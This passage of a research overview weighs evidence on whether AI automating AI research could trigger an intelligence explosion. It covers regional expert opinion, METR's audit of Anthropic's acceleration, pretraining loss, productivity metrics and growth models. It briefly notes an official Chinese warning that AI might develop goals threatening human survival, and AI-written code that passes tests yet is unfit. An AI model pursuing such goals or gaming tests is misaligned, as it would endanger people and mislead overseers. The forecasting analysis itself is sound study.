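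In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, by contrast, respondents from Asia, taken together, gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, while those from North America gave it the same chance within 74 years. The 44-year gap is more than three times the 13-year shift that followed ChatGPT. But AI Impacts grouped people by where they had studied as undergraduates, so some of the Asian group may have been working in California. The result is also a decade old and doesn't show whether respondents expected a takeoff. Still, it makes it hard to argue that researchers from Asia have always expected slower progress.

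In 2024, Nick Corvino and a colleague surveyed 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, which supply many of China's AI researchers. About 80% thought AI would do more good than harm. When they rated possible causes of human extinction, AI came last, behind dangers such as nuclear war and pandemics. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the students answered before advances in reasoning and coding made recursive self-improvement a practical goal. Most of the students were also not AI researchers.

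Many people in China find warnings of an AI apocalypse remote and Western, partly because they trust the state to shut down a dangerous system, according to The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026). Someone could have that trust and still expect superintelligence next year, so the public's optimism is a separate matter from how soon people expect it. People who rely on the state in this way also assume that officials would notice the problem in time and still be able to reach the system.

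China's official policy is not a reliable guide to what its researchers think. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 supports exploring paths to AGI, but the government's practical targets mostly concern putting AI to use. Scientists also pass ideas to officials. In April 2025, Zheng Nanning briefed a Politburo session chaired by Xi Jinping. Zheng, a professor, thinks AGI must sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. Scientists who emphasise physical experience may therefore have helped to write the party line rather than only repeating it.

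The Chinese government has expressed alarm about AI but resists slowing its development. It warned in a safety framework that AI may show a "self-accelerating trend" (Thorbecke 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*), and in a July speech Xi called for AI to always remain under human control (ChinaTalk, *China's Mythos Moment*). But in September the foreign ministry called a proposal by Anthropic's chief executive to slow development "fearmongering" (Lee 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*).

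In November the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI in an "intelligence explosion" could develop goals at odds with people's expectations and threaten human survival. As jacquesthibs notes, the article did not call for a slowdown, and some Chinese readers took the term to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Its publication shows that the subject has become respectable in official circles. Researchers who had kept quiet may now find it easier to speak, which could explain part of any apparent rise in concern.

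### The thinner evidence from Europe

There is even less evidence about Europe. Field and colleagues report scepticism about an intelligence explosion in several European perspectives, particularly from Germany and the United Kingdom. One PhD student contrasted these with "Silicon Valley's completely different mindset". That student worked in a neighbouring scientific field and was one of only two participants who objected to the term "intelligence explosion", so the remark may reflect the student's own view as well as the region's.

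Some people in Europe disagree with that scepticism. The chief executive of Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, was among those who had predicted AGI within five years. Häggström rejects Hattiangadi's argument that forecasts of superhuman AI by 2030 are baseless, and both work at Swedish universities. An average for the United Kingdom or Sweden would hide these disagreements, and a small sample could easily miss one side.

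The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades. Over 20 years ago, he proposed a machine that would change its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent. In practice, such proofs are extremely hard to construct. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, reports that Schmidhuber still expects AI to overcome the remaining barriers to improving itself. But he thinks the real leap will come when AI can handle the physical world as well as a person.

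Schmidhuber's reasoning overlaps with the Chinese idea of a physical loop but goes further. If robots learn to operate every machine that people can, they could build more robots, which could build still more. The number of robots could then grow exponentially, and a slow learning process could run in millions of places at once. If 1,000 robots could build another 1,000 in a year, and the total kept doubling every year, there would be about a million after ten years. This growth would become an intelligence explosion only if the robots also found ways to build their successors faster and make them more intelligent.

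Schlak's other sources disagree about software. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist in Canada, gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance of arriving within two years and a 50% chance within five. He has a financial stake in the answer, because he and the German computer scientist Richard Socher are among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence, a start-up that has raised more than $650 million to build such a system. Zitong Yang, who had just completed a doctorate on the subject at Stanford, thinks that AI still depends on people to choose its goals and can't reliably judge its own results.

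None of these four is good evidence of what researchers working in Europe expect. Schmidhuber is at a university in Saudi Arabia, and Socher has built his companies in Silicon Valley. A survey that sorted people by where they studied might count both as European, while one that sorted them by employer would not.

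## What AI can already do in AI research, and how much it speeds research up

A few American companies hold most of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research, which makes it hard for outside researchers to find out. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let outsiders study some of its evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

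The main measurement uses benchmark scores. No single benchmark can track progress for long, because early models fail nearly all of it and later models pass nearly all of it. Anthropic therefore keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI, which puts many benchmarks on one scale. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that analysts estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so they can compare models that have no benchmarks in common. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first.

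METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR made other reasonable choices in the analysis, the ratio ranged from 1.1, which would hardly count as an acceleration, to 2.9.

The ratio falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its recent rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case Anthropic's record would be the better guide to real ability.

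Progress might also have jumped once, when Claude Mythos Preview appeared. A jump alone doesn't fit the scores of Anthropic's internal models, but the forum user dprkay redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fitted quite well. If that description is right, the lasting acceleration is smaller than METR's figure of 1.9, because part of that figure came from a jump that may not repeat.

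The measured acceleration also depends on which earlier period the recent pace is compared with. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the research group Epoch AI dates the start of a faster trend across the field to early 2024, about when METR's comparison period starts. Anthropic may therefore have doubled a pace that was already fast. But METR thought Anthropic's own progress during that period might have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger than it was.

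### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

AI progress can speed up without AI being the cause. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures in April, and attributed it to reasoning models, which use a method invented by people to work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic gave a similar explanation for Mythos Preview. In a passage quoted by *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, it said that, based on interviews with the staff involved, the gains it could identify came from human research, with no significant help from AI. It added that this was the evidence it was least able to support publicly.

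METR agrees that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It thinks AI's share has grown since then, and guesses that AI now causes most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models did not cause the acceleration. This does not rule out the computing power used for experiments, which Tadepalli argues explains much of it.

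METR's reasons for the 80% are not public. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of progress in algorithms, with the stated aim of removing information that could help other developers go faster. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The 80% is therefore a judgement, and other people who saw the same evidence might give a different number.

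How much weight that judgement deserves depends partly on METR's independence. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. One member of the team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. Partway through the evaluation, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR disclosed all this, and acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

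Some evidence suggests that Anthropic had not been exaggerating. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speedup from AI at less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic gave a central estimate just under twofold in a confidential version that METR read. It acknowledged that the true speedup could be more than twofold, but thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

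The AI Futures Project's figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution assumes that the causes of a doubling in speed multiply, with a factor of 1.74 from AI (2^0.8) and 1.15 from everything else (2^0.2). Adding the causes instead, so that AI provides 80% of the extra speed, gives 1.8. Both methods give about 1.7 if we start from the measured 1.9 rather than a rounded 2. The arithmetic is sound, and the inputs matter much more than the choice of method. The table shows AI's factor for other values, using the multiplying method.

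| Overall pace compared with before | AI's share 60% | AI's share 80% | AI's share 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (all developers) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| 1.9 (METR's main estimate) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 2.8 (top of METR's interval) | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

The 1.7 is approximate for two reasons. METR's 80% applies to the acceleration now, while the 1.9 is an average over a year in which AI's share was growing. AI was also already helping researchers a little before October 2025. If it was making progress 5% faster then, its full effect now would be about 1.8.

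Some discussions of the assessment include a different 1.7. Mowshowitz cites it as an earlier estimate of the acceleration from all causes, from the report Anthropic published with one of its Haiku models. Adding the newest internal models raised that estimate to 1.9. Even 1.7 would have surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt, whose formula for research progress appears earlier, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

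### OpenAI's pretraining record

Anthropic may not be the only company speeding up. On 22 November, OpenAI published evidence of its own acceleration in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which records how well its models learned to predict text during pretraining.

Loss measures how poorly a model predicts text it has never seen. The model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and the less probability it gave to what actually came next, the higher its loss. OpenAI measured loss on its own code. METR, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), calculated from OpenAI's measurements that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

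The speed is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power cuts loss by a tenth. Starting from 1.00, the first increase brings it to 0.90 and the second to 0.81, so the second reduces loss by less but takes ten times as much additional computing power. A company that adds computing power at a steady rate should see loss fall ever more slowly. OpenAI's fell faster, so either the company increased its computing power much faster than before or it found much better ways to use it.

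Unlike most benchmarks, loss can still measure progress after models answer every question correctly. But loss falling seven times faster doesn't mean that AI capability is improving seven times faster. Nobody knows how much a small improvement in prediction will improve a model's ability to plan a project, and a gain measured on code may be smaller for other text. The record also doesn't show what caused the faster fall. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it already had in mathematics, which suggests that the company did not think this had begun in pretraining.

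The record weakens the argument that METR happened to study an exceptional company. But it can't confirm METR's figure of 1.9, because the two measures are on different scales and there is not yet a way to convert between them.

### Why code volume and staff estimates mislead

Before METR's assessment, most public evidence of a speedup came from counts of code and people's own estimates of how much AI helped them, which are easy to collect but hard to interpret.

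By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's new code, but that share doesn't show how much total output has grown. Claude's share would be 80% if an engineer who used to write 100 lines a day now wrote 20 and left 80 to Claude, with no increase in output. It would also be 80% if the engineer still wrote 100 lines and Claude added 400.

Counting total output avoids that problem. Anthropic found that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

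Kwa tried to estimate how much the extra code sped up research. If researchers spent half their time coding before AI, the simplest economic model gives an uplift of the square root of eight, about 2.8, even if AI helps only with code. The model assumes a particular relationship between coding and the rest of the job, which nobody has measured. Extra code might substitute well for other work, because a researcher can run many quick tests instead of thinking hard about one, or poorly, because someone still has to read all the results.

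Kwa found that how well extra code substitutes for other research work hardly matters when code output has risen eightfold, because two effects almost cancel out. If extra code is a poor substitute, researchers will spend less time on coding, so AI must have made each hour of it far more productive. If it is a good substitute, they will spend nearly all their time on coding, and a smaller gain per hour is enough.

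| How well extra code replaces other work | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (simplest model) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| Very well | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

This result depends on the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, but AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial of programmers, those who used AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. A middle value of 1.8 would reduce Anthropic's eightfold rise to about 4.4-fold and the uplift to around twofold. Kwa doubts that longer code explains much more than this, because output more than tripled between late 2025 and the second quarter of 2026, when AI was already writing most of the code.

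People also use AI to write things they would never otherwise have bothered to write. Kwa's colleagues at METR have used it to diagram how the tasks in a project depend on one another, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis to check a single point. These can be useful, but rarely as useful as the code someone would have written by hand. After allowing for such problems, Kwa estimated an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone. Others at METR disagreed with the assumptions and the conclusion.

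Code can also pass every automatic test and still be unfit to use. A March 2026 entry in METR's *Notes* reports that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a standard benchmark's tests. The models that wrote those changes are now old, but the gap between passing a test and satisfying an expert comes up again in research judgement.

Asking people how much AI helps them avoids counting lines of code, but people are poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly chose which tasks experienced open-source programmers could use AI on, and measured how long each task took. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and outside experts had predicted 38–39%, according to METR's summary on the website of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, yet the programmers still believed afterwards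 that it had made them about 20% faster.

The trial used the tools of early 2025, so it doesn't measure how much current AI helps. When METR repeated it with newer models, 30–50% of the programmers held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI (METR, 2026). The repeat trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI helps most, and probably underestimated the speedup. The first trial's lesson about self-reports still applies, although people who have used AI every day for a year may judge the speedup better than the programmers of early 2025 did.

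Anthropic's surveys of its staff have further weaknesses. For its February risk report, the company asked employees whether its model could do certain research jobs. METR (2026) criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. METR (2026) also reports that four of the 18 people in a later survey thought Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on the software around it. If two more or two fewer people had thought so, the share would have been 33% or 11% instead of 22%.

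Estimates of how much more people produce with AI also vary widely. Participants in METR's survey of engineers and researchers, most of whom work outside METR, reported about a twofold gain. Anthropic's research staff reported about a fourfold gain in March. By November, staff informally estimated it at about twelvefold, according to Cotra.

Cotra thinks a number that high could be right, and reaches a similar one by working backwards from METR's doubling. Larger training runs also contribute to progress, so for the overall pace to double, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. If researchers and experiments matter equally to that improvement, and computing power for experiments grows no faster than before, researchers must work four to nine times as fast. They also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. Cotra suggests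 the uplift may now be about tenfold, but considers much higher and much lower figures plausible.

The estimates from Kwa and Cotra are hard to reconcile. If uplift was 2.5 in the second quarter and 10 by October, it quadrupled in about five months. That could have happened, since Anthropic's models improved a great deal over the summer. Part of the difference may be that Kwa's figure left out help with work other than coding. The gap also shrinks if AI's own contribution to the speedup is a factor of 1.7 rather than 2, because a smaller speedup requires less uplift.

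### Having ideas and carrying them out

All these figures describe research as a whole. For a takeoff, it matters more whether AI is speeding up every part of research or only the parts that come after someone has decided what to do. In April, Anthropic wrote that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". In the autumn, METR still found that AI could not make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, although researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon do so.

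AI is already very good at carrying out some kinds of research task. Winsome Marketing reports that in one of Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview achieved a 52-fold speedup on an optimisation problem, while a skilled person achieves about fourfold in four to eight hours. The task suits AI because a computer can measure every attempt and the goal never changes. In April, Claude also carried out an open-ended AI safety project, proposing and testing hypotheses without instructions at each step. That work included deciding what to try next, so carrying out research can also involve coming up with ideas.

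METR has begun to test the parts of AI research that are harder to measure. Its capability update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), examined the abilities of publicly available models that bear on AI research. METR added tasks that would take people much longer than the old ones, and tasks that call for judgement. Some abilities were still improving exponentially. But when models had to design new evaluations for METR to use, its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

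Sayash Kapoor, who with Narayanan regards AI as a normal technology, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results. Designing an evaluation is a real part of AI research, so this failure matters more here than the one in philosophy. But it is only one task, and METR's staff judged the result by whether they would use it, which is a high standard for anyone who has not worked there.

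The most favourable evidence on AI's research judgement comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 recruited experts. The models designed experiments and drew conclusions, but a fixed coding agent wrote the code and ran the experiments, so a model that programs well could not make up for poor choices by trying more of them. The test also counted computing power, which laboratories say they lack.

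Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental computing power as the best human attempt on each task. If the best human attempt needed 100 hours on a chip to reach a certain result, Opus 5.5 would need about 43. This is a demanding comparison, because the best attempt could come from a different expert on each task. The efficiency of the best models had been doubling about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, they would have matched the best human attempts only three or four months before Opus 5.5 appeared.

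"Shadow evaluations" have given a much less favourable result. In these, an AI attempts the research behind an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors judge its work. The model can't have read the answer during training, and the judges know the problem better than almost anyone. They rejected the attempts by Claude Opus 4.8.

These results are compatible, partly because they concern different models. Opus 4.8 is older than Opus 5.5, and if efficiency doubles every three months, a model can fall well behind in half a year. The newer model might do better in a shadow evaluation, though success at choosing experiments doesn't guarantee it.

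The tests also measure different things. TasteVal gives the model a research task and measures how few resources it needs to make progress. Someone has already decided that the task is worth doing and how to measure success. In a shadow evaluation, the model has to produce a whole piece of research that satisfies an expert, which includes choosing an approach, noticing if it isn't working, deciding when the evidence is strong enough and seeing which of its findings matter.

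Small weaknesses can add up over a whole project. If a paper depends on 20 decisions and a model gets each one right 95% of the time, it will get all 20 right only about 36% of the time. A good researcher usually notices their mistakes and goes back to fix them, but the AI agents in the experiment Salvaggio cites failed to do this. An AI like that could choose individual experiments better than an expert and still produce a worse paper.

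Each test has its own bias. TasteVal needs tasks that a computer can score, so it leaves out research whose value becomes clear only later. The authors in a shadow evaluation may prefer their own approach and undervalue a good result they didn't expect. A fairer version would ask them to judge human and AI attempts without knowing which was which.

If AI research is mostly the scaling and fixing that Anthropic describes, TasteVal is the better guide, because it resembles that work quite closely. If research depends on a few people who see that everyone is working on the wrong problem, a shadow evaluation comes closer to testing that ability, although the authors have already chosen the question.

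### What each camp can fairly conclude

People who expect a takeoff soon have evidence that AI now does more than help researchers type faster. An outside group with unusual access thinks AI is the main reason for Anthropic's current pace, and on at least one careful test a model chose experiments better than experts did. But they can't fairly claim that AI is ready to run a laboratory. Their forecasts for 2027 depend on newer models avoiding the earlier failures in shadow evaluations, and on METR's staff starting to find AI-designed evaluations useful. Both could happen quickly, but nobody has published evidence that they have.

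A doubled pace of research is consistent with the view that AI will speed up the work without a runaway takeoff. Lambert already allows for experiments that go ten times faster while human understanding improves much less. A model that regularly found and completed research that experts consider important would be evidence against his view. TasteVal does give some reason to doubt his claim that only a few exceptional people have intuition, because choosing informative experiments is a large part of what researchers mean by intuition.

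People who consider a takeoff mistaken or far off have a harder case to make than they did a year ago. Their argument that AI produces only more code, and not more progress, can now be right only if METR misread a large body of internal evidence or Anthropic's benchmarks no longer reflect real ability. Either is possible. They can also point out that most of the measurements cover well-specified problems, and that outsiders have to take the crucial 80% on trust. Narayanan's objection is less affected by this evidence, because he questions whether faster progress on benchmarks amounts to faster progress in science, which neither AECI nor pretraining loss can measure.

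## Whether the feedback would grow or fade

If AI takes over AI research, progress will probably jump, and the camps' second main disagreement is about what happens after that. Better software would give a company more and better automated researchers, but every discovery would also leave harder ones to make. The hypothetical Mara expects the growing workforce to outweigh the growing difficulty, while Ivo expects the opposite.

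### The standard growth model

Researchers usually study this race with a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how economies produce ideas. Applied to AI, it tracks software quality, *A*, which usually means how efficiently a company's methods use computing power. If a new method reaches the same ability with half the computing power, *A* doubles. The model is:

speed of improvement = constant × A^(1 − b) × (research effort)^k

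The exponent *k* describes how much extra effort helps. When *k* is 1, twice as many researchers improve the software twice as fast. When *k* is lower, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by less, because some of them duplicate one another's work. The exponent *b* describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. When *b* is 0, a team of fixed size improves the software by the same percentage every year. When *b* is 1, the team adds the same amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total.

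Automation makes research effort depend on *A*. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers. Replacing research effort with *A*, and dividing by *A* to get a percentage, gives:

growth rate = constant × A^(k − b)

If *k* is greater than *b*, each doubling comes sooner than the last as the software improves. If the two are equal, growth stays steady. If *k* is smaller, each doubling takes longer. Researchers call the ratio of *k* to *b* the returns to research effort, or *r*. Progress keeps speeding up only while *r* is above 1.

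Suppose *b* is 1 and the first doubling after automation takes six months.

| k | First three doublings | Tenth doubling alone | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 16 months | 1.7 months | 35 months |
| 1.0 | 18 months | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 22 months | 39 months | 182 months |

Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take under three years in the top row and more than fifteen in the bottom row, though *k* differs by only 0.5. A small disagreement about an uncertain number can therefore put two people in opposite camps. Kokotajlo and Erdil, for example, agreed that their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 were not hugely different, according to Patel.

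In the table, the fastest and slowest cases are only about seven months apart after three doublings, so after the first year of automated research we might still not know which case we are in.

If the top row continued, the doublings would become so short that *A* would reach infinity after about 46 months, which no one expects. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, treats such results in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* as a sign that something missing from the model must take over first. One candidate is the time each trip around the loop takes. Ord proves that growth can reach infinity in a finite time only if the length of each trip shrinks towards zero. If each trip always takes at least a month, progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity in a finite time.

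In the top row, every doubling after the sixth takes less than three months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) point out in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that training a leading model can take three months or more. They suggest that companies could get around this by repeatedly improving one model after its main training. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* argues that training time need not stop progress from accelerating, since more efficient methods could also shorten the training itself. Nobody knows how much either approach can achieve.

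### Estimates of the returns to research

To estimate *r*, researchers compare how fast research effort and software efficiency have grown. If efficiency doubled three times while effort doubled twice, *r* would be about 1.5. In an early report, *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Forethought researchers Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns.

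*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, Epoch AI, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. The central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9, all above the threshold of 1. But the widest 90% range ran from 0.38 to 2.71, and only the range for language models lay entirely above 1.

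Chan and colleagues worked out what these estimates would mean if they held after automation and nothing else slowed progress. Averaged across the three fields, *k* is 1.40 and *b* is 1.01. Each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before. If the doubling time started at 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

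A *k* of 1.40 is odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of 2.6. Economists normally assume that *k* is at most 1, since people get in one another's way. Either AI research is unusual or the number of papers is a poor measure of effort. Ho and Whitfill give a reason to suspect the measure. Language models rely on ideas from other fields, such as a design feature of the transformer that came largely from computer vision, and a count of language papers misses that work.

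They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025. Each year, software efficiency roughly tripled, while the company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold. If computing power counts for two thirds of research effort and staff for one third, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96. This method avoids counting papers but leaves out everything OpenAI learned from outsiders, whose numbers probably grew more slowly, so including them would raise the estimate. This estimate is just below the threshold, while the other method's is comfortably above it, and both methods have known faults.

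All these estimates draw on years when companies were adding chips very quickly, and some improvements help only at large scale. The transformer, for example, helps much more in large training runs than in small ones. Chan and colleagues warn that some of the progress credited to better ideas may have come from more chips, which would make *r* look too high for a period when the supply of chips is fixed. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which could make *r* look too low.

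In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden adjusted historical estimates of *r* down because experiments need computing power, and up because AI researchers would become smarter as well as more numerous. They expected full automation to make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They gave about a 60% chance that progress would then keep accelerating, at least at first. That estimate depends on how much a smarter researcher contributes compared with several ordinary ones, which nobody has measured well.

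### Whether a shortage of chips would stop it

The simple model leaves out computing power for experiments. A company could have a million automated researchers and still have to queue their experiments on the same chips. According to the bottleneck argument, extra researchers would soon add almost nothing. METR found no clear bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic has not yet had nearly that many researchers per chip.

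How strong the argument is depends on how easily thinking can replace computing. Economists describe this with a formula that combines the two inputs, here given equal weight:

research speed = [½ × (computing power)^ρ + ½ × (labour)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The number ρ ("rho") measures how well one input replaces the other. When ρ is zero, the formula becomes the square root of labour times computing power, and more labour always helps. When ρ is below zero, more labour cannot push research past a certain speed. The table shows how much research speeds up when labour grows and computing power stays fixed.

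| ρ | Twice the labour | 10 times | 100 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No limit |
| −0.2 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

One estimate for American manufacturing corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. If AI research were similar, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make it less than six times as fast. Ideas would keep getting harder to find after research reached its top speed, so progress would then slow. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with any ρ below zero, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as software improved. If ideas did get easier to find, human researchers could have set off an explosion without AI.

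Even when ρ is zero, research depends on computing power as well as labour, so *r* has to be multiplied by labour's share of research effort. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about a third, which cuts their estimates of *r* from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6. Using the labour exponent of 0.55 from Greenblatt's rough formula instead gives about 0.7 to 1.05. On either figure, an explosion that depends only on running more copies looks unlikely. The copies would also have to get better at research to bring *r* back above 1.

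Davidson's essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), published by Forethought, is the fullest reply to the bottleneck argument. He argues that evidence from factories is a poor guide to AI research. In the factory cases, the amount of labour per machine changed by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The evidence also covers the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. In one small survey, eight AI researchers guessed that progress would be about six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best rather than its median.

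Davidson also finds a low top speed hard to believe, given what unlimited talent could do with today's chips. It could make every program more efficient, design better experiments, run them at a smaller scale and stop the unpromising ones early. A washing machine factory offers few such opportunities. He thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. In that range, a shortage of chips would barely matter until research labour had grown about 100,000-fold.

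His most disputed reply is that research needs experiments rather than computing power as such. When software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Chan and colleagues point out that the same improvement also makes the company's largest models more powerful. If experiments have to resemble those models to be informative, they must grow too, and the company can run no more of them than before.

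Davidson answers that the number of experiments close to the largest scale has fallen over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of chips. Software kept improving anyway. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the argument, in which progress depends entirely on such experiments. It is weaker evidence about a future in which the supply of chips is fixed, because total computing power grew throughout that decade.

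Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the question with data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, so they looked at how far each company shifted its spending from people to chips. The shift was large when measured in raw computing power, which suggests that chips and researchers replace each other easily. They then took into account that experiments have to grow with the largest models. The price of such an experiment had risen faster than pay, and the same data suggested that researchers and experiments can hardly replace each other.

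The two results point to opposite conclusions about an explosion, and the data can't show which is right. There were only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Epoch AI has since estimated that in 2024 OpenAI used about nine times as much for experiments and other research as for its final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over the years, the second result could be badly wrong.

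Better research judgement is another way around the shortage, since a researcher who chooses well learns more from each experiment. In the AI Futures Project's model, automating more coding helps less and less as chips for experiments run short, and the fastest takeoffs come from improving judgement alone. TasteVal gives this some support, because Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much computing power as the best human attempt. But a company can save only so much by avoiding wasteful experiments, because it still has to run the useful ones.

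In 2025, Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that, despite any shortage of chips, software alone would deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year, which he called an explosion. This is compatible with the 60% chance of some acceleration, because progress could speed up for a while without going nearly that far.

### Exponential costs

Lambert and Naam both object that steady progress takes exponentially growing resources. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that a model gains about 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index when its effective computing power, meaning chips multiplied by software efficiency, grows tenfold. Gaining 30 points therefore takes a hundred times as much effective computing power, and gaining 45 points takes a thousand times as much.

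This is why Lambert expects AI researchers to help companies keep up with rising costs, not escape them. He also doubts that companies can keep devoting the same share of their growing computing power to research, especially as they prepare to go public and investors look harder at their finances. His Interconnects essay on "lossy" self-improvement cites the "complexity brake", Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen's idea that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder. The complexity brake corresponds to a high value of *b* in the growth model.

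Exponential costs don't rule out an explosion, because software efficiency can grow exponentially too, but they do set a minimum strength for the feedback. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for an explosion, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by about 15%. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. Compounded over those points, the 15% gains would also roughly double research productivity, which is just enough to keep the next doubling from taking longer than the last.

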